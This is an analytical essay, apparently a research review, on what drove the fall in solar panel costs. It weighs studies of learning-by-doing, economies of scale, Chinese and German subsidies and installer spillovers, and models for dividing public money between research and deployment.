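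Better hardware also lowers the cost of labour per watt. If an electrician takes an hour to install a panel and charges $30, installation costs 10 cents a watt with the 300-watt panel typical of 2012 and 6.5 cents with the 462-watt panel of 2025. An analyst who compared only installation costs per watt would credit installers with this fall of about a third, although they work no faster.

Klemun and colleagues built a model that attributes such savings to the panel. A complete solar system now costs about 1% of what it cost in 1980, and changes in soft features account for only 10% to 15% of that fall, less than earlier studies had estimated, according to *Why soft technology matters for the clean energy transition*, an account from HKUST, the lead researcher's university. Soft technology improved more slowly than hardware, and its improvements spread less readily between countries, because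 a faster permit office in one city did nothing for other cities, while any country could import better panels. Countries that started with cumbersome procedures largely kept them, and soft costs became a larger share of the total.

In 2012 Nemet expected learning-by-doing to matter more in installation than in panel factories. But he noted that if competitors can copy what an installer learns on the job, each firm has a reason to let others gain the experience first. Klemun and colleagues found that four decades of growing sales produced little improvement in the installation process, though this doesn't show that installers can't learn.

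The 2025 list of innovations has the same imbalance, with few soft innovations. Several of these date from the past decade, such as fast-track permits and standard templates for wiring diagrams. Companies and research organizations developed most of the innovations in panels, while city governments, states and professional associations developed some of the others. The installation part of the list concentrates on the United States, where these costs are comparatively high, so it may miss improvements elsewhere. According to TaiyangNews, a solar trade publication, the 2023 study recommends standardizing equipment so that it takes less time to install, and improving procedures directly, for example by automating permitting.

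### Events that a cost equation leaves out

In a 2019 commentary, *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, Green objected to the whole approach of the 2018 decomposition. He argued that Kavlak and colleagues had overlooked a "butterfly effect" of chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. pv magazine's *The butterfly effect of Chinese PV listings* (2019) describes one of his examples, in which several Chinese solar manufacturers listed their shares on the New York Stock Exchange a few years before the 2008 financial crisis. The listings gave them access to American investors and helped move production to China.

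Kavlak and colleagues can calculate how much larger factories saved, but their equation has no variable for the decisions that led to those factories. The cost advantage of Chinese firms in Pillai's data suggests that the move to China mattered in its own right. Green's stronger claim, that panels would have stayed expensive without these particular events, is much harder to support. Other investors or countries might have built the factories a few years later, and neither a decomposition nor a narrative can rule that out, because we can observe only one history of solar power.

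Nemet tells this history in his book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*. The background material for Hear This Idea's interview with him, *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, covers topics from US energy research budgets to the origins of the German Green Party, which was part of the government that passed Germany's Renewable Energy Law in 2000. His earlier case study, from 2012, divides the history into phases. Research dominated until about 1985, and programmes that created markets dominated in the 1990s. In the 2000s, factories kept growing, alongside efforts to cut installation costs.

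Nemet also explains why the design of a subsidy could matter as much as its size. A large factory takes years to pay for itself, so a company builds one only if it expects customers to be there later. Japan's rooftop programme set a subsidy that shrank to zero over ten years, so manufacturers knew what to expect. California's generous incentives of the early 1980s ended suddenly, and Nemet considers them less effective at producing economies of scale. On his account, a subsidy worked partly through manufacturers' expectations of future sales, which cumulative output doesn't measure.

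## Policy changes and wartime orders as tests of cause

Kavlak and colleagues estimate that larger factories saved $1.08 a watt between 2001 and 2012. Crediting that saving to subsidies also requires knowing how large the factories would have been without them, which can't be calculated from the cost equation.

Economists have two ways of estimating what would have happened without a given policy or event. In a natural experiment, they find an event that raised demand or support for some products or places for reasons unrelated to cost, and compare the results with what happened elsewhere or at other times. In a structural model, they write equations for how buyers and manufacturers make decisions, fit them to real behaviour, and solve them again with the subsidies removed. A natural experiment needs fewer assumptions, but its result may hold only in the setting where the event took place.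 A structural model can estimate how the world market would have developed without subsidies, but its estimate depends on the equations chosen.

### American military orders in the Second World War

Nordhaus objected to experience curves because cheaper products sell more, and because cumulative output usually rises too steadily to be told apart from time. To limit both problems, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production during the Second World War in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* The armed forces ordered equipment because they were fighting a war, not because it had become cheap. According to INET Oxford, where Lafond and Farmer work, output also rose and then fell, which makes the effects of output, experience and time easier to separate.

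Suppose a factory makes 10, 20, 40, 80, 80, 40, 20 and 10 units in successive months. Its cumulative output triples in the second month, from 10 to 30, but grows by only 3% in the last, from 290 to 300. With a learning rate of 20% per doubling, experience would cut the unit cost by 30% in the second month and by 1% in the last. If outside progress alone lowered the cost, it would fall by about the same percentage every month. If cost depended only on the current rate of output, it would rise again as orders fell. Solar production has not risen and fallen in this way.

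Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled a large collection of data on wartime products, including several new datasets. They found that growing experience and progress that came with time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in cost. If solar panels followed the same pattern, an extra doubling of cumulative output would cut their cost by about 11%, not the 20% on the experience curve. They conclude that this supports using policy to raise demand for critical technologies.

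The half of the fall in costs credited to time may include progress that the war caused. If engineers learned something while building one kind of aircraft and used it on another, the saving on the second would look like outside progress, even though it came from military orders. In that case, the orders caused more than half of the fall. On the other hand, factories that had just switched from civilian goods to unfamiliar weapons probably had easy improvements to make, so a solar industry with decades of experience may gain less from each doubling of cumulative production.

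### Subsidies to buyers and the research of panel makers

The war shows that demand can lower cost, but it doesn't show how subsidies to households and power companies affect the firms that make their panels. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) uses a structural model to estimate this effect for 2010 to 2015. The data cover quarterly sales in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world by 15 manufacturers, which together made about 70% of the world's conventional silicon panels. Gerarden measures each firm's technical progress by the most efficient panel it sold in the United States, using records of more than 425,000 installations.

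Gerarden first estimates how sales respond to prices and subsidies. Because demand and costs both affect panel prices, he uses changes in the prices of silicon, silver and aluminium to isolate the price changes caused by costs. The solar industry bought most of the world's polysilicon in these years, so a surge in demand for panels could have raised the price of polysilicon. He therefore repeats the estimate with only silver and aluminium.

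He does not observe manufacturers' costs in each market, so he infers them from market shares. A firm that sells more panels pushes down the price of all the panels it sells, and this hurts a large seller more than a small one. A firm therefore sells a lot only if its costs are low. The marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more watt, is

$$mc = P\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{q}{Q}\right)$$

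where $P$ is the price, $q/Q$ is the firm's share of the market, and $\alpha$ is the percentage change in sales when price rises by 1%, a negative number. Suppose the price is $1 a watt and $\alpha$ is −2. A firm with 20% of the market must then have a marginal cost of 90 cents, and one with 4% a cost of 98 cents. Gerarden compares these inferred costs with each firm's efficiency to estimate how much more efficient cells reduce cost.

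The last step estimates how much it costs a firm to raise its efficiency. Each quarter, a firm decides whether to spend money on research and new equipment to do this. Firms made these investments slightly less than once a year on average. Because the model gives the extra profit an improvement would bring, the fact that firms didn't improve more often implies a minimum cost. The estimates are in line with what the publicly owned firms reported spending on research and equipment.

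Gerarden then simulated the market without subsidies. If manufacturers' costs had stayed the same, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity between 2010 and 2015. When he also let manufacturers respond to the smaller market by innovating less, which kept their costs higher, installations were 78% lower.

The second figure is less secure. Gerarden estimates that better efficiency explains between 3% and 32% of the fall in marginal cost over these years, a range that includes the 10% to 12% from Pillai's regression and the engineering model for slightly earlier periods. Panel prices fell by 75%. Suppose costs fell as much. A panel made in 2015 with no gain in efficiency since 2010 would then have cost about 9% more if efficiency accounts for 3% of the drop, and about twice as much if it accounts for 32%. If each 1% rise in price lowers sales by 2%, the price would have to be about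 50% higher to reduce sales from 49 to 22. The jump from 51% to 78% therefore seems to require efficiency to account for much more than 3% of the fall in cost.

His estimate of the effect of efficiency assumes that firms with more efficient panels don't tend to have other cost advantages. Large firms may both run better laboratories and buy their materials more cheaply, in which case he credits efficiency with some of the saving from bulk buying. He also assumes that buyers care only about watts, but a more efficient panel needs less roof space and labour per watt, so some buyers will prefer it at the same price. A firm could then have a large market share because customers like its panels, and he would wrongly attribute that share to low costs.

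There are biases in the other direction too. Buyers in Gerarden's model do not wait for cheaper panels next year. Other researchers found that simpler models like his give household price effects about 30% smaller than models that allow for waiting. More importantly, a firm's marginal cost in his model doesn't depend on how much it produces, so a larger market cannot make panels cheaper through bigger factories or practice. Subsidies can lower costs only through research and investment that raise efficiency.

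Kavlak and colleagues claim that market-stimulating policies caused about 60% of the earlier fall in cost. This assumes that growing sales led firms to do more research. Gerarden estimated that response, but for a later period and only one kind of improvement.

He also found that without German subsidies, manufacturers would have innovated less and their panels would have cost more everywhere. German consumers and taxpayers paid for the subsidies, but he estimates that 86% of the extra installations that resulted from this innovation were outside Germany. About 13% of the panels in his sample went to Germany, so the benefits spread roughly in proportion to each market's size.

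### Subsidies from Chinese cities

Gerarden's model leaves out the money that Chinese governments gave directly to manufacturers, which was a large part of the industry's history. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) studies this support by comparing cities. Chinese city governments control much of their own spending, and their officials have career reasons to build up local industries. From 2007, some cities offered solar firms tax breaks, cheap loans and land, and payments for new production lines.

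The researchers read every solar regulation in a national legal database and found 78 city subsidies with a stated amount of money. They sorted these into payments for producing panels, for innovation and for installing panels. Hefei, for example, offered to pay 12% of the cost of a new production line, Guilin gave 10,000 yuan to firms whose research centres earned a provincial certificate, and Beijing paid 1 yuan a watt for installations. By 2020, 43 of 358 cities had adopted a subsidy. The researchers linked the subsidies to the patents, revenue, capacity and exports of 1,718 panel makers.

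Cities with promising solar firms were probably more likely to subsidize them, so simply comparing subsidized cities with others would be misleading. The researchers therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences. For each group of cities that adopted a subsidy in the same year, they built a weighted average of cities that never did, choosing weights so that it followed a similar path to the subsidized cities before the policy. If patents then rose from 10 to 30 in the subsidized cities and from 10 to 18 in the weighted average, the estimated effect would be 12 patents.

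The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The outcomes are on a scale close to a logarithm, so a value of 0.5 means an increase of roughly 65%. No city subsidized innovation without also subsidizing production, so the last column shows the effect of both together.

| Outcome | Installation subsidy | Production subsidy | Production and innovation subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
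| Patents by solar firms | 0.24 (0.28) | 0.87 (0.23) | 1.06 (0.37) |
| Number of solar firms | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.38 (0.16) | 0.41 (0.15) |
| Revenue | 0.06 (0.28) | 1.77 (0.62) | 2.50 (0.82) |
| Production capacity, to 2013 | 0.59 (0.47) | 2.50 (0.58) | 2.93 (0.77) |
| Exports, to 2016 | 1.15 (1.15) | 4.30 (1.50) | 6.09 (2.37) |

For all subsidies combined, patents rose by about 64% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 143%), from 13.1 to 21.5 a year in the average city. The effect grew gradually and lasted for at least 13 years. The entries for exports are harder to read as percentages, since 4.30 would imply a more than seventyfold increase. Many cities exported no panels at first, and on this scale the measured size of a change from no exports to some exports is almost arbitrary.

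A rise in patents might mean only that firms filed more worthless ones to please officials. The researchers weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, and the effect was similar. They also trained a computer program on 3,299 hand-labelled patents to recognize improvements in production processes, such as cutting costs or reducing errors. Both production and innovation subsidies raised the number of these patents, which suggests that making more panels led firms to find better ways of making them. This is some of the best evidence that production itself leads to improvement. But a firm may have discovered a patented process in a laboratory, so the patents don't show that routine practice was the cause.

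#### Weak effects of installation subsidies

The table shows that a city's subsidy to its own buyers does little for its own manufacturers, because households in Beijing can buy panels made in Wuxi. It doesn't show that subsidizing buyers does little overall, because the comparison can't detect an effect that reaches all cities equally. German subsidies raised demand for panels from every Chinese city, so their effect cancels out when the researchers subtract one city's growth from another's. The method underestimates the effect of any subsidy that also helps manufacturers in the comparison cities.

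Banares-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested this spread in slides from July. Cities next to a subsidized city had about 45% more solar patents than similar cities elsewhere, with a margin of error from 20% to 75%. Their solar firms also had higher revenue. So neighbouring firms gained more from nearby subsidies than they lost to the competition those subsidies created. However, if solar manufacturing was growing in some regions for other reasons, cities there could have adopted subsidies while their neighbours grew anyway. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also acknowledge mild differences in trend before the subsidies for some outcomes. The synthetic mixture corrects for differences visible beforehand, but not for a city that knew it was about to attract a major manufacturer.

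#### From cities to the whole country

Adding up the city estimates wouldn't give the national effect, since some firms would have grown at the expense of firms in other cities. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues therefore built a structural model in which cities trade panels, firms decide whether to innovate, and knowledge spreads between firms with a delay. The legal texts don't give a consistent size for each subsidy, so the researchers chose the sizes that made the model reproduce their city estimates: 16% of production cost, 8% of the price of solar electricity to the buyer, and 12% of the cost of innovating.

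Their main result is that the subsidies explain 40% to 50% of the growth in China's solar innovation and revenue and of the fall in solar prices. A 2026 working-paper version gives the same range. In the model, prices fall by 25% between 2006 and 2020 without the subsidies and by 50% with them, so the subsidies explain half of the fall in the model. But actual panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019. The 25 points due to subsidies are about 27% of that decline, or 17% if both are measured on a logarithmic scale. The price in the model does not match the price of a panel exactly, but the difference between the modeled and actual declines is too large to ignore, and the subsidies explain less than half of the actual one.

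Some of that saving also comes from the subsidy itself rather than from better technology. Firms in the model set prices at a fixed percentage above their costs, so a 16% production subsidy lowers a subsidized firm's price by 16% even if the firm makes panels exactly as before. Chinese taxpayers pay part of the cost. The lower price helps a buyer in Spain as much as a better production line would, but it lasts only as long as the subsidy.

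The shares for innovation and revenue, in contrast, are probably too low. In the model, innovation grows by 270% without subsidies, and the subsidies add another 300 percentage points. The paper divides 300 by 670, the final level as a percentage of the 2006 value, and gets 45%. Dividing by total growth, 570%, gives 53%. The same correction raises the share for revenue from 38% to 46%.

The researchers also conclude that innovation subsidies were the most cost-effective. In the model, each dollar of the actual subsidies added $1.65 to the revenue of Chinese energy manufacturers. Spending the same budget mainly on innovation, in every city, would have added $5.24 per dollar. Spending it all on subsidies for buyers would have added $1.04, and spending it all on production subsidies would have added $1.69. Subsidies for buyers did relatively well at benefiting Chinese electricity consumers,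 because more of the panels stayed in China.

The case for innovation subsidies relies much more on the model than on the city data. Only ten cities subsidized innovation, and all of them also subsidized production. The estimated effect on patents is 1.06 for innovation subsidies and 0.87 for production subsidies, with standard errors of 0.37 and 0.23, so the difference could easily be chance. The proposed policy would also pay about 75% of the cost of innovating, six times the rate the researchers inferred for real cities. Its advantage depends on how freely knowledge spreads. When the researchers halved the strength of these spillovers, the gain to consumers from the innovation-heavy policy fell from 52% to 27%, still more than the 13% from the actual subsidies. Counting revenue as a benefit also ignores that the workers and materials could have produced something else. The ranking of the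 policies is therefore more credible than the dollar returns.

### Learning among Californian installers

A subsidy that gives firms practice is easier to justify if competitors can copy what those firms learn. A company that keeps the benefit of its experience has good reason to sell cheaply at first to gain it, and doesn't need public money to do so. But suppose each new installation teaches every installer in the state something that saves them $1,000 in total. A firm with 5% of the market gains only $50 of that, and will ignore the other $950 when it sets its prices.

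Bollinger and Gillingham (2013), in *Learning-by-Doing in Solar Photovoltaic Installations*, tested for this kind of learning with data on every solar installation in California from 2002 to 2012. Installers suit this test because they work locally. If practice lowers cost, an installer that has done more jobs should have lower costs than a less experienced competitor in the same month, when both pay similar prices for panels. If the knowledge spreads, an inexperienced installer should also have lower costs in an area where its rivals have done more work. Bollinger and Gillingham call these effects internal and external learning, and point out that external learning also makes it easier for new firms to enter the market.

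Comparisons like these avoid the problem of a single national trend, but they have other weaknesses. An installer that was efficient from the start wins more customers and so gains more experience, which makes experience look more useful than it is. Rivals in one area also share a permit office and a pool of electricians, so an improvement in either could look like knowledge passing between them.

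Bradt's *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry*, a later study of Californian installers, attributes the vast majority of the fall in installers' costs to knowledge from other firms. Rivals' experience lowered a firm's cost far more than its own did, whether Bradt assumed that firms learn equally from all rivals, more from those in the same county, or more from those that install the same type of panel. He also estimates that California's subsidies to buyers increased the number of installers by 9% and the number of installations by 4%. One would expect the effect on the number of firms to be larger if newcomers could use what established installers had learned.

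This result is partly arithmetic, because a small installer's rivals have together done hundreds of times as many jobs as it has. Even if it learned very little from each rival's job, it could learn more from all of them combined than from its own work. The rivals' total also rises steadily for every installer, much like the national experience curve, so gains from outside improvements such as better mounting hardware are more likely to be mistaken for learning from rivals.

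Menzilcioğlu (2025), in *Equity in Transition*, reports new evidence of learning spillovers from data on individual US rooftop systems and uses it to reconsider the complaint that solar subsidies mostly benefit wealthy households. If a rich household's purchase makes panels cheaper for later, poorer buyers, the subsidy is less regressive than it looks. Neither this work nor Bradt's contradicts Klemun and colleagues' finding that installation procedures improved little over four decades, because most of what installers learn can pass to rivals and still save only a few cents a watt.

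### Bigger markets and new designs

The studies above measure how much demand lowered the cost of panels already being made. They can't measure the loss of designs that nobody developed because companies were working on others. *The Two Faces of Market Support* (Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues, 2013) examined this possibility through case studies and interviews in the solar industry. It distinguishes *exploration*, the search for new technologies, from *exploitation*, getting more out of existing ones, for example by building another factory.

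They found that growing markets had both effects. Higher sales gave firms more money for exploration, but firms with mature silicon designs put a larger share of their investment into expanding production, because it could earn a quick return. Firms working on younger designs could not profit from mass production in the same way, and had to compete with silicon panels that became cheaper every year. Hoppmann and colleagues therefore warned that generous support for sales could lock the industry into its established technology too early.

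*The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), by the Washington think tank ITIF, makes a harsher version of the argument. It accepts that Chinese subsidies lowered prices greatly but says that they undermined promising alternatives. Some patent evidence points the same way. *The Power of Industrial Policy*, a preliminary 2025 paper by Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, reports that the extra competition from subsidized Chinese manufacturing had a negative effect on solar innovation worldwide.

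Growing markets paid for a great deal of research. Trina Solar, a large Chinese manufacturer, told investors in 2014 that it was concentrating its research on cell efficiency and manufacturing yield to save on raw materials. Industry analysts told Gerarden that the big manufacturers, Chinese and Western, had excellent laboratories. The median panel installed in the United States was 14.1% efficient in 2010 and 17.0% efficient in 2015. In Chinese cities that subsidized production, firms patented more even without special support for research.

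This counters the claim that subsidies for sales and factories reduced innovation overall, at least within China, but not the worry that they narrowed the range of designs. Gerarden notes that the manufacturers in his sample mostly improved established technologies whose patents had expired, and one family of silicon panels made up about 88% of world production in the period he studied. A firm that doubles its research budget and spends it all on silicon will raise efficiency and patent counts while leaving other designs undeveloped. Hoppmann and colleagues' interviews are consistent with that outcome, but they can't show that an abandoned design would have ended up cheaper than a silicon panel at 9 cents a watt. Silicon's record so far makes that hard to believe, though there is no comparable record for designs that nobody scaled up.

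### Which gains came from demand, and who shared them

Demand lowered cost in each setting where researchers could test it, but not always through the same driver. The wartime evidence is the best on the direction of cause, since falling prices were not the reason anyone ordered weapons. It doesn't identify the driver, though, because "experience" there covers anything that improves as production accumulates. The driver is private research in Gerarden's model and learning-by-doing among installers. In the Chinese cities, both are likely, because subsidized production led to more patents, including patents on manufacturing processes.

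Neither solar model isolates economies of scale, which were the largest driver after 2001 in the engineering estimates and the one most obviously linked to sales. Gerarden's model excludes them by design, so his 78% covers only part of the effect subsidies might have had on cost. In the Chinese model, larger sales help firms pay the fixed costs of production and innovation, but the researchers report no separate estimate for the effect of factory size.

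The estimates can't be added together either. The Chinese no-subsidy scenario still includes growing foreign demand, which German and Japanese subsidies helped to create, while Gerarden removes subsidies to buyers but leaves Chinese support for factories in place. If low-cost Chinese factories were profitable only because subsidized Europeans were buying, removing either policy would have prevented much of the same fall in price, so adding the estimates would count that part twice.

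The studies differ most on how much rivals gained. Gerarden assumes that manufacturers learn nothing from one another because they keep their laboratories separate, though he allows that seeing a competitor succeed with a new process may prompt others to adopt it. In China, a doubling of patents by the other solar firms in a province was associated with about 8% more revenue for a firm, compared with about 6% for a doubling of its own patents. But doubling everyone else's patents takes far more research than doubling one firm's, so each rival patent is worth much less to the firm than one of its own. Among installers, rivals' experience produced most of the gain. This ordering makes sense because manufacturers can hide their machine settings, while installers work where anyone can watch them.

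## Economic models for dividing money between research and deployment

Even if extra demand makes panels cheaper, a government might lower their cost more by spending the same money on research instead of deployment (getting more panels made and used). Economists who model this choice use economic theory to justify spending public money at all, and usually use the two-factor curve to estimate what each dollar achieves.

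### Why firms do too little research and too little practice

Suppose a panel maker could save the whole industry $16 million with a $10 million research project. If competitors copy the result and the firm keeps only half of the saving, it gets back $8 million, so it turns the project down, although the industry would have come out $6 million ahead. Economists call this a market failure, because firms pursuing their own profit leave a worthwhile project undone. The same problem arises in production if rivals learn from a firm's experience, as they seem to among solar installers.

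A subsidy can correct either failure by paying for the part of the benefit that goes to others. Economies of scale inside one firm don't justify a subsidy in the same way. If doubling a factory's size would make panels 10% cheaper, the owner already has a reason to do it, because the owner can keep the saving or use it to win customers. So Kavlak and colleagues' estimate that larger factories saved $1.08 a watt after 2001 doesn't by itself justify subsidies, even if subsidies led companies to build those factories.

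Pillai found that production equipment became cheaper as the whole industry invested more, so a firm that orders machines may lower its rivals' costs as well as its own. Firms may also be unable to raise the money to show that a new way of producing energy is commercially viable, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and keeps small start-ups out. A 2019 proposal from the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, lists increasing returns to scale alongside knowledge spillovers as a market failure in energy. Pollution from fossil fuels is a separate reason to expand solar power, whatever happens to the cost of panels.

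### A rule for the next dollar

In the two-factor curve, $C = C_0X^{-a}K^{-b}$, where $X$ is cumulative output and $K$ is the knowledge stock. For small changes,

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -a\,\frac{\Delta X}{X} - b\,\frac{\Delta K}{K}$$

A dollar of research adds a dollar to $K$ after a lag, so it lowers cost by the fraction $b/K$. If it takes a subsidy of $s$ to sell one more watt, a dollar of subsidy adds $1/s$ watts to $X$ and lowers cost by $a/(sX)$. Research is the better buy when

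$$\frac{sX}{K} > \frac{a}{b}$$

$sX$ is roughly the cost of doubling cumulative output at the current subsidy, and $K$ is the cost of doubling the knowledge stock.

In an invented industry with a knowledge stock of $10 billion, cumulative output of 100 gigawatts and a research exponent of 0.1, a $1 billion research grant adds 10% to the knowledge stock and lowers cost by 1%. A $1 billion subsidy at 50 cents a watt adds 2 gigawatts of sales, or 2% of cumulative output. If $a$, the exponent on cumulative output, is 0.32, which corresponds to a 20% learning rate, the subsidy lowers cost by 0.64%. If most of that learning rate comes from other causes and $a$ is only 0.1, the subsidy lowers cost by 0.2%.

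Research wins in both cases, but it doesn't win at every level of subsidy:

| Subsidy per extra watt | $1 billion of research | $1 billion of subsidy, $a$ = 0.32 | $1 billion of subsidy, $a$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1% | 0.64% | 0.2% |
| $0.25 | 1% | 1.28% | 0.4% |
| $0.10 | 1% | 3.2% | 1% |

When the necessary subsidy is between 10 and 32 cents a watt, the right choice depends entirely on $a$, the exponent that is hardest to estimate when growth is steady. The ratio $a/b$ is even less certain. Criqui and colleagues' two pairs of rates for solar panels imply ratios of 0.4 and 3. In the invented industry, subsidies would beat research only if the necessary subsidy were below about 4 cents a watt at the first ratio, or about 30 cents at the second.

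The rule applies to the next dollar, and both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. With $a$ at 0.32 and a constant subsidy of 50 cents, research should get all of the first $5.6 billion and 24% of each dollar after that, which is $b/(a+b)$. With $a$ at 0.1, research should get the first $40 billion and half of everything after that. A large enough budget should fund both, but the threshold differs between the estimates.

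### Electricity, fading gains and feedback

Buyers of subsidized panels already pay for most of the value of the electricity, and the subsidy covers the rest, so the full value should not be counted again. But buyers don't pay for the benefit of preventing pollution. If that benefit is worth 20 cents a watt over a panel's life, an extra watt costs society at most 30 cents instead of 50. With $a$ at 0.32, deployment then lowers cost by 1.07% per billion dollars of net cost, slightly more than research does.

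However, governments rarely subsidize only the extra buyers. Gerarden estimated that, at fixed manufacturing costs, about half of solar installations between 2010 and 2015 depended on subsidies. If half of the buyers in the invented industry would have bought panels anyway, each extra watt costs the government about $1, and the gain per dollar spent on deployment falls by half.

The gains also fade. Two extra gigawatts add 2% to a cumulative total of 100 gigawatts, but if that total grows by 30% a year, it reaches about 371 gigawatts after five years. The same extra panels then lower cost by 0.17% instead of 0.64%. A research grant whose value depreciates by 10% a year keeps 59% of its effect after five years, provided other research holds the stock at $10 billion. In a fast-growing industry, much of a sales subsidy's effect is to bring the same cost reduction a little earlier.

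Cumulative output in these formulas never depreciates, although workers forget and factories scrap old machines. Miketa and Schrattenholzer (2004), in *Experiments with a Methodology to Model the Role of R&D Expenditures*, applied depreciation and a time lag only to research, for consistency with earlier work, and described the evidence for the curve's form as limited. Boucher (2021), in *A two-factor learning model for private sector industrial firms*, notes that most studies of the curve concern public research on renewable energy, and proposes a different formula for private companies' choices.

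Research and deployment can also raise each other's returns. Barreto and Kypreos (2004), in *Endogenizing R&D and Market Experience in the "Bottom-Up" Energy-Systems ERIS Model*, describe evidence that wind power research programmes seem to have worked better when they tackled problems that operating turbines had revealed. They also cite Watanabe, who found that research, a growing market and falling prices reinforced one another for solar panels in Japan. A larger market also makes any given improvement more valuable. Cutting a cost of 30 cents a watt by 1% saves $30 million a year in an industry that sells 10 gigawatts a year, and $300 million in one that sells 100.

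### Planning the world's electricity supply

Both 2004 papers used ERIS, a computer model that calculates the cheapest way to meet the world's demand for electricity over many decades. The researchers added the two-factor curve so that the model also sets the research budget for each technology.

Miketa and Schrattenholzer applied it to wind and solar power. For solar panels, they estimated an output rate of 17.5% from data for 1971 to 1997, but they couldn't isolate the effect of research in the data, so they fixed the research rate at 10%. In the cheapest plan, research spending on both technologies drops at first and exceeds its 1990s level only after 2040, when the market is large. A higher research rate generally raises the best research budget. A higher output rate lowers it, because building more capacity then provides cost reductions that would otherwise have to come from research.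 Over the whole period, research saves 3.7 times what it costs, though they present this figure only as an illustration.

The advice to postpone research depends on when the market grows. In the model's results, wind and solar capacity stay insignificant until 2030, but the world had installed almost 3 terawatts of solar panels by the end of 2025. The model also limits how fast a new technology can spread, and these limits almost entirely determined deployment. The cheapest plan either left a technology out or built it as fast as the limits allowed. Miketa and Schrattenholzer acknowledge that this left little to analyse about the trade-off between buying capacity and paying for research.

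Barreto and Kypreos gave the model a cap on carbon emissions and a limited research budget to divide among six technologies. The resulting plan funded research on a technology only alongside large spending on capacity, and left part of the research budget unspent. Solar panels, with an output rate of 25% and a research rate of 10%, got the largest share. Barreto and Kypreos warn that real research often comes before any sales, and that their formula covers only technologies already on the market.

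When Barreto and Kypreos raised the yearly depreciation of knowledge from zero towards 15%, solar's share of the research money fell, while efficient gas-fired plants kept more of theirs, although the research rate for those plants was only 2%. The formula makes a technology more expensive when its knowledge stock shrinks, and gas plants supplied so much electricity that preventing even a small increase in their cost was worthwhile. This result is doubtful because Barreto and Kypreos kept the exponents fixed, as they acknowledge, while Kobos and colleagues' regressions show that the estimated exponents change with the depreciation rate.

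Barreto and Kypreos also argue that if the exponents on output and research were equal, the money should in principle go to deployment, because new capacity produces energy as well as experience. That holds only if doubling output costs about as much as doubling the knowledge stock. In the invented industry with both exponents at 0.1, doubling output costs $50 billion and doubling the knowledge stock costs $10 billion, so research lowers cost five times as much per dollar. The pollution prevented by deployment would have to be worth 40 cents a watt to make up the difference.

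### Paying for the benefits that rivals receive

The ERIS studies model a single plan for the whole world, so they don't include firms that copy one another. *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation* (Fischer and Newell, 2008) focuses on this copying in a model of the US electricity industry. Renewable energy firms do research and gain experience in a five-year first stage, and both lower their costs in the twenty-year second stage. Firms keep a share $r$ of the benefits of new knowledge, and rivals get the rest.

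If a firm keeps a share $r$ of the benefits of its research and loses the rest to rivals, the best research subsidy pays a share $1-r$ of the research costs. Fischer and Newell set $r$ at 0.5, consistent with estimates that research returns about twice as much to society as to the firm, so the government should pay half of the cost.

The best subsidy for generating a kilowatt-hour in the first stage is the rivals' share of the later savings that this kilowatt-hour makes possible. With the cost function that Fischer and Newell use, it comes to

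$$s = (1-r)\,a\,D\,\frac{G}{Q}$$

where $a$ is the exponent on output, $D$ is the number of years of later savings after discounting, $G$ is the yearly cost of generating renewable power in the second stage, and $Q$ is the cumulative output by then. Their baseline has $a$ at 0.15, $D$ at 5.3, $G$ at about $12.5 billion and $Q$ at about 2.1 trillion kilowatt-hours, which gives 0.24 cents. The full solution, in which the subsidies enlarge future output, gives 0.3 cents, or 4% of the price of electricity. Fischer and Newell conclude that it is hard to justify large subsidies on the basis of learning, at least for relatively mature technologies such as wind.

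On its own, the research subsidy is worth $0.20 billion a year and the learning subsidy $0.02 billion. The research subsidy is worth more because it adds proportionally more to what already exists. It pays half the cost of research, which raises research from 3% of renewable revenue to 12%. The learning subsidy of 0.3 cents raises cumulative output by only a few per cent in five years, because the industry has already produced about ten years' worth of output. The exponents for research and learning are both 0.15, so they don't explain the gap. Fischer and Newell started from a typical learning-curve exponent of 0.3, reasoned that it includes the effect of companies' research, and divided it equally.

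A research subsidy alone was an expensive way to cut carbon emissions in the model. To cut them by 4.8%, the government would have to pay 88% of research costs, and research would have to grow about fortyfold. This would cost 12.5 times as much as charging for emissions, compared with 2.5 times as much for a subsidy on renewable output. A research subsidy does almost nothing about pollution until the new technology is ready. But combining both subsidies with a price on emissions lowered the price needed for the same cut from $7 to $4.50 a tonne.

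Fischer, Newell and Preonas (2013), in *Environmental and Technology Policy Options in the Electricity Sector*, updated the model and separated mature renewables, such as wind, from advanced ones, such as solar. They again found more to gain from correcting the market failure in research, and judged that ambitious production subsidies were unlikely to be worth their cost. The best policy subsidizes early learning at a different rate for each technology and stops once that technology matures.

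Both papers assume that rivals receive the same share of the benefits from research as from practice, for lack of evidence to distinguish them. The results of their formulas are proportional to that share. If rivals get nearly all of what an installer learns, as the Californian estimates suggest, the learning subsidy for installation should be almost twice as large. If panel makers can hide their machine settings, the learning subsidy for factories should be smaller. The advantage of innovation subsidies in Banares-Sanchez and colleagues' model of Chinese manufacturing also depends on how much knowledge spreads.

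### How the best mix changes as a technology matures

The case for research is strongest before a product is on sale. Nemet and Baker (2009), in *Demand Subsidies Versus R&D*, studied solar cells made entirely from organic materials, which were not yet commercially available. They asked experts what research might achieve and fed the answers into a model of manufacturing cost. In the model, successful research brought the cost of electricity down to their target of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, but subsidies to buyers without research did not. Learning-by-doing and economies of scale had less effect than successful research. Because research can fail, a government would have to weigh this result by the odds of success the experts gave.

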